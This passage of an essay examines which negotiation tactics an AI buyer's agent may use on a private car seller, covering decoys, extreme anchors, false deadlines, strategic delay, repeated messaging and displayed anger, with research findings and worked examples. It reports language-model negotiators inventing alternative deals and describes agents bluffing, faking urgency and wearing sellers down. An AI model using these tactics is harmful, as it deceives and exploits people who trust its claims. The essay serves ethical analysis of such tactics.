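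One defence is that the agent has only changed the owner's options. Claudia Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for tactics that change how a person sees a choice, not the choice itself. But according to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that this line is clear. In *Othello*, Iago makes Othello suspicious by planting a handkerchief, which also changes the outside world. A decoy likewise works only by changing how the owner sees the other two offers.

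Another defence is that the agent has to present its offers somehow, and any presentation will influence her. The entry uses an example to answer a similar defence of "nudges", which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. A man on a crowded underground train is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The decoy is even harder to excuse, because the agent had no need to add it.

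The same offer could be innocent if the owner had said she couldn't hand over the car for three days, because $8,400 on that day would then be a real option for her.

### When the answers disagree

The four questions can lead to different verdicts on the same tactic. A teenager's nagging for a phone passes the test of exposure, because it works even though the parents know exactly what is going on. It can still be manipulative if they give in against their better judgment. Misdirection in sport fails the test, because it stops working once the opponent sees it coming, yet players accept it as part of the game.

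A true and relevant claim can also exploit an error. Suppose the owner has asked for $9,500 and told the agent about the dealer's offer of $8,000. The agent can describe its own offer of $8,500 as $500 more than the dealer's or as $1,000 less than she asked. It will naturally choose the first description, which may make the offer feel better than it is. But the comparison also gives her a real reason to accept, and she knows both figures. The tactic seems fair because it would still have most of its effect on someone immune to framing, whereas a decoy would have no effect on someone who didn't make the error it exploits.

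When the answers conflict, whether the tactic works through reason or error should usually matter most. If a tactic stops working once the counterparty knows about it, that suggests it relied on a mistake, but a tactic that still works may also be manipulative. What the counterparty thinks on reflection helps determine whether she made a mistake by her own standards. This ordering is a judgment, and a strict defender of the hidden-influence account would reject it.

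### Can someone on guard be manipulated?

One objection is that an opponent cannot manipulate someone who is already on guard, as people who bargain usually are, and that if she gives in anyway, the choice is hers. The car's owner knows that the agent is trying to buy cheaply, at least if it has told her whom it represents, so she can discount its compliments, question its comparisons and ignore its third offer. The father's guilt trip works because his daughter cares what he thinks, and a patient is swayed by a surgeon's wording partly because she trusts the surgeon, but nobody has to trust a buyer's agent.

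Some definitions support the objection. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and an agent that openly wants a low price does not seem to do that. But the owner can be certain that the agent wants a low price and still not notice how it is trying to get one, for example by making one of its three offers a decoy.

Even if the owner notices the decoy, knowing about a bias does not remove it. In a familiar optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. A decoy may work similarly: the owner may recognise the $8,400 offer as bait and still find $8,500 more attractive than she did before she saw it. To correct for this, she would need to know how far her judgment had moved, which she cannot measure.

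Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As she nears 30, she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision. The example is hypothetical, so it shows only that such a case is conceivable. Experiments can measure how much a warning helps in practice, and the answer may differ from one bias to another.

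Being on guard helps in some ways. A suspicious owner will check the listing at $8,600 and ask why the agent mentioned it. But her suspicion may also lead her to dismiss a true claim or walk away from a deal that would have suited her.

A more cautious version of the objection is that opponents can manipulate each other, but that doing so in a contest is not wrong. Sophie Gibert uses negotiation, along with legal advocacy and games, to argue that manipulation is not wrong by default. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the ethics of manipulative tactics in these fields is very much in dispute, so Gibert's examples cannot settle the matter. Parmer adds that even if such tactics are permissible there, the reason may be competitive conventions that serve goods the participants share, such as enjoyment. Such conventions could excuse a feint in basketball, but they do much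 less to excuse a decoy aimed at a woman who is selling her car because she needs the money.

The objection also makes the targets of manipulation responsible for preventing it. Klenk criticizes the hidden-influence account for the same reason, since he thinks it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Education would have a limited effect here, because private sellers get little practice at resisting such tactics, while an AI negotiator may learn which ones work from thousands of conversations.

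## Anchoring and extreme first offers

An opening offer of $6,000 may lower the price that the car's owner finally accepts, even if she never thinks the offer is fair. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members. People who saw 10 then estimated the share at 25 per cent, while people who saw 65 estimated it at 45 per cent.

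### Why a number pulls

The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. The owner starts from $6,000, works upwards and stops at the first price that seems plausible. If anything from $8,500 to $10,000 seems plausible to her, she stops near $8,500. If she had started above $10,000 and worked down, she would have stopped near $10,000.

A rival explanation, *selective accessibility*, is that a number brings to mind the evidence that fits it. To reject $6,000, the owner has to consider it briefly, and as she does she thinks of the scratched door and the worn tyres. Those thoughts stay with her after she dismisses the offer. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* describes car mechanics who, after hearing a low number, concentrated on a car's worn belts and ailing clutch and paid less attention to its low mileage.

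Neither explanation is well established, and psychologists know much more about how large the effect is than about what causes it. If people stop adjusting too early, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of the key results behind selective accessibility.

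Some of the anchoring effect may not be a mistake. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), discuss the theory that people treat a number as a hint because they assume nobody would mention it without a reason. They doubt that this explains much in bargaining, where people have cause to be suspicious. But *Tandem anchoring*, a study of offers such as "$7,200 to $7,600 for my car", argues that people use an offer to judge the other side's limit and how extreme a counteroffer they can make without being rude. If the owner concludes from the $6,000 offer that this buyer will probably never pay $9,500, she is reasoning sensibly from weak evidence, but she would be making an error if she also concluded that the car was worth less.

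### What the experiments found

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether expertise protects people from anchoring. They had estate agents and business students look round a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them all the same packet of information except for the list price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. The estate agents valued the house at about $67,800 on average when given the lowest list price and about $75,200 when given the highest. The $18,000 difference in list price moved their valuations by about $7,400, or 41 per cent of the difference, compared with 48 per cent for the students. A list price is usually some evidence of a house's value, but these professionals had inspected the house themselves.

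In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three bargaining experiments with business students, and whichever side made the first offer got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the first mover's alternatives or limit. The car's owner could do this by asking herself what the buyer would have to pay for a similar car elsewhere. However, Orr and Guthrie's tables give samples of only 19 and 16 for people who had such information, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the opening number and the price. Samples that small can't show whether the first offer's effect had disappeared or only weakened.

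Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from 16 articles and found an overall correlation of 0.497 between opening offers and final prices. They mistakenly interpret this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer adds roughly fifty cents to the final price. A correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, and it could be 0.5 even if each extra dollar added only a dime. One experiment in their sample allows an estimate in dollars. William Bottom and Paul Paese had people bargain over a used truck, and told the buyers that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else. The buyers paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 on average, or about 32 cents more for each extra dollar in the figure they were told. That increase isn't purely the result of bias, because a seller's alternative is relevant to what a buyer should offer.

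The correlation was 0.54 where people had little information besides the anchor, 0.38 where they knew something about the other side's position, and 0.37 among experienced negotiators. These comparisons rest on few studies and the margins of error overlap, but they suggest, as one would expect, that anchors have less influence on people with more information or experience. A private seller who knows little about the market and has nobody to ask has neither, and is probably more susceptible.

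*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, one of two recent and much larger meta-analyses, covers 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgments. High and low anchors pushed people's average answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart, a large effect by the usual conventions. It stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was random or when people had money at stake. The wheel of fortune experiment is therefore a poor guide to a car sale, where the first offer isn't random, which should strengthen the effect, but people have money at stake, which should weaken it.

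*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 bargaining studies with 16,334 participants in total. Ambitious first offers won better prices than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. Going first gave an advantage of 0.42 standard deviations, but several of the corrections for publication bias reduced that to about zero. The effect of ambitious offers looks more robust, though it shrank to 0.56 under one correction and 0.32 under another. How low the agent opens therefore probably matters more than whether it makes the first offer. Nearly all of the evidence comes from written scenarios, laboratories and classrooms, so we can infer little from it about people selling their own cars.

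### The price of an insult

An extreme offer can also end the negotiation. Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended people and made some of them walk away. Powerful and less powerful negotiators were equally offended, but the less powerful ones left. A weak position therefore does not necessarily keep people negotiating. An owner with a bill due on Friday may stop replying and lose a deal she needed.

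Petrowsky and colleagues confirmed across seven studies that ambitious offers led to more deadlocks and left the people who received them less satisfied. Both findings held up well in tests for publication bias. In two new experiments, more than 2,000 participants played a buyer who received an opening price from a seller. In one, the buyer could pay up to $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller asked for $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher demands drew higher counteroffers but also made buyers angrier, and that anger largely accounted for the expected deadlocks and the damaged relationship.

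A buyer's agent therefore has to trade a better price against a greater risk of no deal. An illustrative model shows how the sums might go in the car sale:

price = 0.25 × first offer + 0.75 × $9,000

Here $9,000 is the midpoint of the bargaining zone, and the weight of 0.25 is invented for the example. An opening of $6,000 leads to a price of $8,250, and an opening of $8,500 leads to $8,875. The extreme opening saves the buyer $625. (The formula can't hold for every opening. Below $5,000 it gives a price under $8,000, which the owner would refuse.)

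The buyer values the car at $10,000, so he gains $1,750 from a deal at $8,250 and $1,125 from one at $8,875. If the milder opening always leads to a deal and the extreme one fails with probability q, the extreme opening pays when

(1 − q) × $1,750 > $1,125

which holds as long as q is below about 36 per cent. That is a lot of room. The average effect on deadlocks that Petrowsky and colleagues found would roughly double the odds of failure, for example from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. The true risk may be higher, because, as Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, observe, the tasks researchers use tend to push negotiators towards agreement. Still, a buyer who cares only about this one purchase may do well to let his agent insult people.

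Suppose the extreme opening offer leads to no deal one time in five. The buyer's average gain still rises by $275, from $1,125 to $1,400, while the owner's falls by $675, from $875 to $200. The $400 difference is the average surplus lost because some negotiations end without a deal.

Repeated dealing ought to discourage extreme first offers. Maaravi and colleagues (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, found that buyers who anchored made more on a single deal, but that in a market the tactic reduced total profits through deadlocks and longer negotiations. An AI negotiator may escape much of that penalty because it can easily write to fifty sellers at once. A buyer who wants one car loses little by offending forty of them, though each of those forty people may have spent an evening on the negotiation.

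### When software names the number

People may also give more weight to an offer from software. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, ran five studies covering sales by shops to consumers, between businesses and between private individuals. People adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they believed it was precise and had comprehensive knowledge of the market. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. In the car model, raising the weight on the first offer from 0.25 to 0.30 would lower the price from $8,250 to $8,100. If that extra $150 came mainly from poorer sellers, an agent would take more from them even if it made everyone the same first offer.

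*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) questions whether people are biased when they move towards a number that an AI system suggests. Following good advice is not an error, but an owner selling her car to a buyer's AI agent isn't getting advice. The agent may know every recent sale in the county and still offer far less than the car would fetch, because it works for someone who wants to pay little. Her mistake is to assume that a well-informed agent's offer is an honest estimate of the car's value.

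Shen and Jin reduced the effect by casting doubt on the AI's infallibility. An agent could easily try something similar by saying that it represents the buyer and that its offer is not an estimate of the car's value. This might not work as well, since doubting a machine's accuracy is different from doubting whose side it is on.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models, which were not told where to open, with people from an earlier study. The negotiations were over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000, and the seller would accept at least $225,000. The people's offers centred on about $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. When the models acted as buyers, the offers of all four centred on $225,000, the bottom of the zone. The models also tended to stay at the edges of the zone when the researchers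 gave one side more time or better alternatives.

There are reasons to discount this result. The paper's "anchor" comes from a curve fitted to all of a side's offers, not from the first offer alone. The buyer prompts printed in the paper also set a target price of exactly $225,000, so the models may only have been following instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they bargained against copies of themselves. Still, in newer systems too, an instruction as ordinary as a target price can determine how aggressively an agent opens, even if the principal never chose an aggressive opening.

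Anchoring affects AI models too. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told AI sellers to open high and found that AI buyers paid more. In one example, a seller that opened at $2,550 for an apartment settled at $2,150, and one that opened at $2,750 settled at $2,450. Of the two models tested that reason at length before answering, one was less affected, and the other, OpenAI's o1, was less affected only when the researchers warned it about the tactic. An owner's own agent would therefore give her some protection from a low opening offer, depending on which agent she used.

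### Four ways to open low

In the simplest case, the agent makes a low offer without an argument, such as "Would you take $8,100?" This is hard bargaining, because the offer is genuine and relevant, and the owner could accept it. The offer has a legitimate purpose even against someone immune to anchoring, since it tests whether she would sell at that price. It may also pull her judgment down, but that is a side effect.

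An offer of $6,000 is more questionable if the agent has seen the same listings as the owner and knows she will refuse. The offer can then serve to lower her estimate of the car's value and to make a later offer of $8,500 look generous. Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie demonstrated this second effect with students who imagined a dispute over a defective car. The students were more likely to accept a final offer of $12,000 from the seller if the opening offer had been $2,000 than if it had been $10,000. Orr and Guthrie suggest that negotiators might gain by opening with "positions that they cannot possibly justify", particularly against people with little experience or information. That prediction is plausible, but an agent that followed it as advice when facing an unassisted seller would be using the tactic where its success depends most on the seller's error.

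A hopeless offer made only to anchor the owner resembles a decoy offer, which is also made to influence her judgment. The hopeless offer is milder, because she can see that it is absurd and compare it with her own asking price. Some people would allow it for that reason, but the better rule is that an agent should open only with a number it has some reason to think the other person might accept. This rule still allows many low offers, including ones that will probably fail.

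The agent could also offer $7,940 instead of $8,000. Mason, Lee and colleagues, in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, found that precise first offers draw more conciliatory counteroffers, and that people think whoever makes them knows more. If the agent worked out $7,940 from mileage and repair costs, the precision is honest. If it wanted to pay about $8,000 and chose an odd number to suggest a calculation it hadn't done, the suggestion is false and would lose its force as soon as the seller learned how the agent chose the figure. The trick is worse coming from software, because people already believe software is precise. Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, in *Too precise to pursue*, also found that precise offers put people off negotiating at all, because whoever makes them seems inflexible.

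Cherry-picked sales are harder to judge, since every advocate selects evidence. Suppose the agent has found twelve recent sales of similar cars, nine at around $9,500 and three at around $8,300, and mentions only the three. It may point to them as cheaper sales if the cars are comparable and the owner can check them, but it may not write "cars like yours sell for about $8,300", which is false. A message that lists the three sales under the heading "recent sales" falls between these cases. Each entry is true, but the owner will probably assume that software has searched the whole market and reported what it found. The list would be much less persuasive if she knew about the other nine. The agent should either describe the full range or say that it has chosen examples that favour the buyer.

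Invented sales fail every test, and language models sometimes make up similar claims unprompted. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini made up an alternative deal 7 per cent of the time and another model did so 5 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people. Telling an agent to be truthful is a weak safeguard. A developer could do better by letting the agent cite only sales it can trace to a stored record.

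### Someone has to go first

Defenders of extreme first offers still have a good argument. *First offers in negotiations*, a review by Oesch and Galinsky, begins, "In every negotiation, someone must go first". Whoever goes first names a number, and any number pulls the other side's judgment toward it. An offer of $9,000 would anchor the owner as surely as one of $6,000. Defenders argue that since no opening offer is neutral, nobody can blame the agent for choosing the one that suits its principal.

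The agent can't avoid the problem by inviting the car's owner to go first, because that choice may also favour the buyer. Often she has already gone first by advertising the car at $9,500, and that price anchors the buyer. But if she hasn't named a price, going first may hurt her. *When your anchor sinks your boat* reports experiments in which one side had full information about the background and the other had none, and both did better when the other side opened. An owner who doesn't know what her car is worth might ask for $8,200 and never learn that the buyer would have paid $10,000. Anxiety makes this worse. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* links anxiety and a weak position with poorer first offers, and software doesn't get anxious.

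Some influence is unavoidable, which excuses an agent for the anchoring effect of a real offer. It is no reason to choose a number only for that effect, or to support it with false precision and a slanted list of sales. Opening offers differ in how strongly they anchor, by $625 in the worked model, and in what else they do. An offer of $8,100 may get the car at that price, while an offer of $6,000 almost certainly won't and would be pointless if it couldn't shift the seller's judgment.

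## Deadlines, delay and an agent that never tires

The car's owner answers messages in the evening, after work, while the agent can answer at any hour and loses nothing by waiting. To judge whether the agent may use this advantage, we need to separate three things that people call time pressure.

Time pressure in a negotiation can come from three sources. The first is a real *cost of waiting*. Until the owner sells her car, she pays for parking and insurance, and each round of haggling takes up some of her evening. The second is a *deadline* that one side sets, after which an offer or the whole negotiation ends. The buyer may be due to see another car at noon on Saturday and want her answer before then. The third is a false or needless deadline. The buyer's agent might write that the offer ends tonight when the buyer would pay the same tomorrow, or the buyer might really withdraw it at midnight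 just to hurry her.

### How patience turns into money

In the three-round car sale example, the agent made the last offer. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies bargaining with no last round, where offers continue until one side accepts. Let d1 be the first proposer's patience and d2 the responder's. A patience of 0.90 means that a gain agreed one round later is worth 90 per cent as much.

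Let x be the first proposer's share of the surplus, and let y be the share the responder would get if it were her turn to propose. By refusing and waiting a round she can get something worth d2·y to her now, so she accepts that much and no less. The proposer keeps the rest, which gives x = 1 − d2·y. The same reasoning on her turn gives y = 1 − d1·x. Combining the two equations gives:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

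For the $2,000 surplus in the car sale, the formula gives these results:

| Agent's patience | Owner's patience | Who proposes first | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Agent | $1,053 (53%) | $8,947 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Owner | $947 (47%) | $9,053 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Agent | $1,835 (92%) | $8,165 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Owner | $1,817 (91%) | $8,183 |

Going first is worth about $106 to the buyer when the two sides are equally patient, but only $18 when the agent is much more patient. Raising the agent's patience from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth nearly $800.

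It may seem odd that the owner would lose a tenth of her gain with every round. Interest on the money would come to a few cents, so most of the loss must come from her time and trouble. Those are closer to a fixed cost per round, a version of the model that Rubinstein also solved. In that version, the first proposer gets the entire surplus if its cost per round is lower. Sending a message takes the agent almost no effort and the owner several minutes, so the buyer would get all $2,000. The same would happen if her cost were only one cent higher than his, which is a good reason not to take the result literally.

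The model assumes that both sides know each other's limits and patience, calculate perfectly and care only about their own money. The owner accepts $8,165 at once because she can foresee how a long negotiation would go. The buyer therefore gets most of the surplus because the agent is patient, even though it sends only one message.

### What people and language models do with patience

People divide money much more evenly than this. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), people bargained in a single session, but each rejected proposal delayed payment by a week for some participants and a month for others. Those with the shorter delay did better, as the theory predicts, but by less than 3.5 per cent of the sum, which would be under $70 in the car sale. About half the first proposals were equal splits. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which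 also gave the two sides unequal patience, found that fairness mattered alongside learning and calculation, and that players tended to refuse lopsided offers.

Fairness may protect the car's owner less than it protected the participants in these experiments. They could see how much money there was to divide, so half of it was an obvious place to settle. She doesn't know that the buyer would pay $10,000, so she can't insist on half of the surplus.

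Kim and colleagues also found that bargainers seemed to exploit other people's eagerness for immediate money. Participants who could be paid straight away did worse against opponents whose own payment would arrive a week late regardless. Cash today is a real benefit to the owner, but the offer may tempt her to accept less than she would think sensible a week later.

Evidence from real sales is mixed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. Kim and colleagues cite the same analysis but consider the field evidence suggestive and at best weakly favourable to the theory.

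Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the eBay data to measure how a slow reply affects the other side. To isolate the effect, they used how long the same person had taken to reply in earlier, unrelated negotiations. When buyers took twice as long, sellers made fewer counteroffers. Sellers were 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept and 0.9 points more likely to decline, with no detectable effect on the final price. One explanation is that a slow reply suggests the buyer isn't very keen. An AI agent's reply time doesn't show how keen the buyer is, because a developer can set it to two seconds or six hours.

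Patience affects how language models bargain with each other. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with full information about each other's limits. As the seller's cost varied, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's model predicts. Telling an agent in its prompt that it was busy and wanted to close quickly made it bargain less patiently. But the researchers inferred the agents' patience from the prices, so they could not check whether the shares themselves matched the model.

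Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made that check with nine newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told the agents how patient each side was and compared the results with a version of the theory in which the buyer has private information. When the seller was much more patient, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13 per cent of the surplus, but the models playing buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, the prediction was 91 per cent and the models got 71. The more patient side therefore got more, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to even than the theory implied. The experimental conditions together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained part.

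Liang and Xu also point out that a round between software agents takes seconds, so an agent's patience is a setting that need not match its principal's. In one set of tests, where waiting was fairly costly for the seller, seven of the nine models earned the seller more when the researchers set the agent's patience higher than the seller's own. The other agent was given the inflated figure as a fact. A car buyer who needs transport by Monday could have an agent that bargains as if it could wait for months. The agent is keeping his urgency private if it merely takes its time, as it may keep his limit private, but if it writes "he's in no hurry", it is bluffing, like Dees and Cramton's house seller with a job starting a thousand miles away.

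### What deadlines do to people

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that people under high time pressure conceded and cooperated more and were more likely to agree. The effect on their strategy was larger when the deadline was close or the negotiation was simple (a car sale is fairly simple), and smaller against a tough, inflexible opponent. An agent that sets a deadline may therefore gain less from it by refusing to move than by making some concessions. Very short deadlines can also backfire, because sides that start far apart may run out of time to agree.

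Conceding under a deadline can be reasonable, since time really is running out, but people may also think less carefully. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) sets out the hypothesis that hurried negotiators weigh information less systematically, rely more on rules of thumb and miss trades that would help both sides. If so, a deadline would make an unassisted seller more susceptible to a low anchor or a decoy.

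Time pressure can make people take more risks or fewer. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) reviewed four decades of research in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* and found that time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 per cent of the measured effects and reduced it in the other 61.5 per cent. A hurried owner might gamble on finding a better buyer or take the certain $8,500.

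Negotiators can also benefit from announcing their deadlines. Moore (2004) argued in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that negotiators hide deadlines they would do better to reveal. According to *Famous Negotiations Cases*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them, although it puts pressure on both sides and gives an opponent who knows about it a reason to concede sooner.

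The car's owner could use this by writing, "I'm selling to the dealer on Friday unless we've agreed by then." She would be telling the agent that the buyer will lose the car by delaying. If she instead wrote, "I have a bill due on Friday," she would reveal that a delay would hurt her, while the buyer could still wait.

An *exploding offer* is one that the other side must accept quickly or lose. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018), in *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets*, set up a market in which sellers would have earned most by making such offers but were reluctant to. An earlier version, *Exploding Offers with Experimental Consumer Goods* (2014), reports that buyers rejected these offers more often than was good for them. Sellers made even fewer of them than the buyers' resistance justified. An AI agent told to get the best price might not share that reluctance.

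There is less evidence about fake countdown timers, which reach zero without the offer ending. *The Time is Ticking* (2023), an experiment with 245 people in a simulated online shop, describes the timers' effects on buying as largely unknown. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that all the manipulative designs it tested increased impulsive purchasing, but the purchases were hypothetical. It would therefore be risky to estimate in dollars how much a claim like "offer ends tonight" affects buying.

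### Does deciding wear people out?

The best-known evidence for *decision fatigue*, the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse, comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then recovered after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who had worse chances anyway, usually came last. Andreas Glöckner later showed that part of the pattern could arise without fatigue if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break.

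The theory of *ego depletion* holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. A replication by 23 laboratories in 2016, with 2,141 participants, found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Another by 36 laboratories in 2021 found an effect of 0.06. These studies used short tasks, so they can't rule out exhaustion after four evenings of haggling, but they give reason to doubt that an agent can predictably wear down a seller's willpower.

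An agent can still wear someone down without any such effect. Suppose the owner spends three minutes reading and answering each message, and values her evenings at $20 an hour. Fifty messages then take two and a half hours, which she values at $50. If she expects fifty more, accepting $50 less to end the conversation is sensible, even if she isn't tired.

### True deadlines and false ones

If the buyer is going to look at another car at noon on Saturday, the agent should tell the owner. The deadline is real and gives her a reason to decide by then, and she would surely rather know about it. But if the agent has known since Wednesday, it shouldn't wait until eleven on Saturday to tell her.

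If the buyer would pay the same on Sunday, the claim is false, and it would no longer pressure her if she knew. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 15* contrasts this fake urgency with the real urgency of a flight with limited seats. FishBargain's random warnings that an item may soon sell out can also create false urgency. Many countries already forbid shops from using false urgency on consumers. A developer could prevent false deadlines by letting the agent announce an expiry time only if the system will withdraw the offer at that time.

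A needless deadline that the buyer keeps is harder to judge. Suppose the agent writes at six in the evening that its $8,500 offer ends at nine, and it does. The buyer doesn't owe the owner more time and has an ordinary commercial reason not to give it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Delay your offer not your deadline* explains that a long deadline lets the other side search for something better with the first offer to fall back on.

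Short deadlines can be fair between well-advised parties. In the 1998–99 National Basketball Association lockout, the team owners threatened to cancel the season unless the players agreed by 7 January. The Program on Negotiation calls the date largely arbitrary, though the players' union had had six months to consider its position. But the car's owner would have only three hours, when no dealer is open. The offer would work mainly by stopping her from finding out whether $8,500 was a good price. The deadline isn't deceptive, but an agent dealing with an unassisted seller should give her time to check, which for a car means at least a working day.

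### Fast replies and slow ones

Suppose the owner sends a message at eleven at night and gets a counteroffer two seconds later. She may feel she should answer at once, although the agent has set no deadline. Quick replies are usually a courtesy, and she would probably want them when she asks a question, but she might not want to accept a price at midnight just because the conversation never paused. The agent can avoid most of this pressure by adding, "There's no need to answer tonight, and the offer will still be open on Thursday." If the buyer objects to that sentence, he is probably hoping to gain from her haste.

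Delay can also be a bargaining tactic. *When Waiting Pays*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments by Preyas Desai and Pranav Jindal in which people bargained over mugs, tumblers and USB drives. In one, 64 per cent bought at a fixed price and 87 per cent bought after the seller unexpectedly interrupted the bargaining. Bargaining without a delay gave about the same results as a fixed price, and the effect disappeared when buyers expected the delay. Desai suggests that people may justify the wait by deciding they must really want the product, or may continue because they have already spent time on it. The second explanation is the *sunk cost* effect, a bias in which people let time or money they can't recover influence what they do next.

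Some buyers also welcomed the extra time to think, so a pause isn't bad in itself. An AI agent may stop to ask its principal for instructions. But it must not claim to be taking an important phone call, the excuse given in one of the experiments, and it shouldn't pause just to make the owner feel committed.

### Fifty polite messages

Suppose the owner has refused $8,500 and asked for $9,000. The agent sends her fifty messages over four days. It rephrases the offer in some, raises it by $5 in others, and asks in the rest whether she has had a chance to think. All the messages are polite and none is false. She accepts $8,550 on the fifth day.

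The questions about manipulation don't quite capture what is wrong here. She knows exactly what the agent is doing, and giving way may not have been an error, since it spared her more evenings of bargaining. She would probably resent the influence if she reflected on it, but people also resent many legitimate refusals.

The better objection is that the agent created the burden she gave up money to escape. Hard bargaining leaves her no worse off than selling to the dealer, but fifty messages take up two and a half hours of her time even if she then sells to the dealer. She could block the agent early, but then she would lose a buyer who might pay $500 or more above the dealer's price.

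Human buyers nag too, but a man who wrote a seller fifty messages would use up his own evenings as well as hers. Most haggling has stayed short because it takes time from both sides. An AI agent saves the buyer that time but not the seller, which is why the pine nut seller complained about AI customers.

A useful test of a delay tactic is whether it would still work if the agent stopped sending messages. A patient agent can offer $8,500, say that the offer stands for three weeks, and wait. If the owner comes back after ten days because nobody has offered more, she has learned something about the market, and the buyer has gained from being able to wait. If she gives in only because the reminders keep coming, the buyer got the price through the reminders rather than through his ability to wait.

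Some persistence is welcome, because people forget to reply, and a seller who refused on Monday may be glad of a second chance on Thursday. Many rounds of negotiation are also fine if the seller keeps making counteroffers, since each one invites an answer. After a clear refusal, though, the agent should write again only with new information or a significantly changed offer, or perhaps to send one reminder before a real deadline. It should stop if the seller asks it to.

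Developers will have to build these limits in. An agent rewarded only for low prices may learn that the fortieth message sometimes works, and nothing in that reward discourages it from sending the first thirty-nine.

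## Emotional appeals and displayed emotion

Suppose the owner turns down $8,500 again. The agent could reply that the buyer has lost his job and needs a car to get to interviews, which *appeals to her emotions*. It could write that her price makes it angry, which *displays an emotion*. Or it could thank her for her patience and ask what she plans to drive next, which *builds rapport*. One message can do all three. The news about the buyer's job may move her even if the agent expresses no feeling. An angry message may work just by persuading her that the buyer won't go higher.

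### Anger as a clue to the other side's limit

In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. Van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam sold a consignment of mobile phones by computer. They thought the buyer was another student, but it was a program that made everyone the same offers. After some rounds they saw a note of what the buyer planned to offer next, supposedly without the buyer's knowledge. Some notes included "this offer makes me really angry", others included "I am happy with this offer", and the rest mentioned no feeling.

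The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. Over six rounds, students lowered their demands by an average of 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the unemotional one and 122 for the happy one. They conceded the most to the angry buyer even though that buyer also made them angrier, which could have made them stubborn.

A second experiment, with 103 students, suggests why. The students thought the angry buyer had a tougher limit than the happy one, and this belief explained part of the difference in their concessions when the buyer conceded little. In that case, they gave up 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the buyer conceded a lot, they gave up 208 and 166 points, a gap that could be due to chance.

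The car's owner may therefore take an angry message to mean much the same as "He can't go above $8,500". If the buyer isn't angry and would pay $10,000, the angry message is a bluff about his limit. Van Kleef cites a 1999 study by Barry in which people found faked emotion more acceptable than false facts or false promises, which fits with how commonly people tolerate bluffing.

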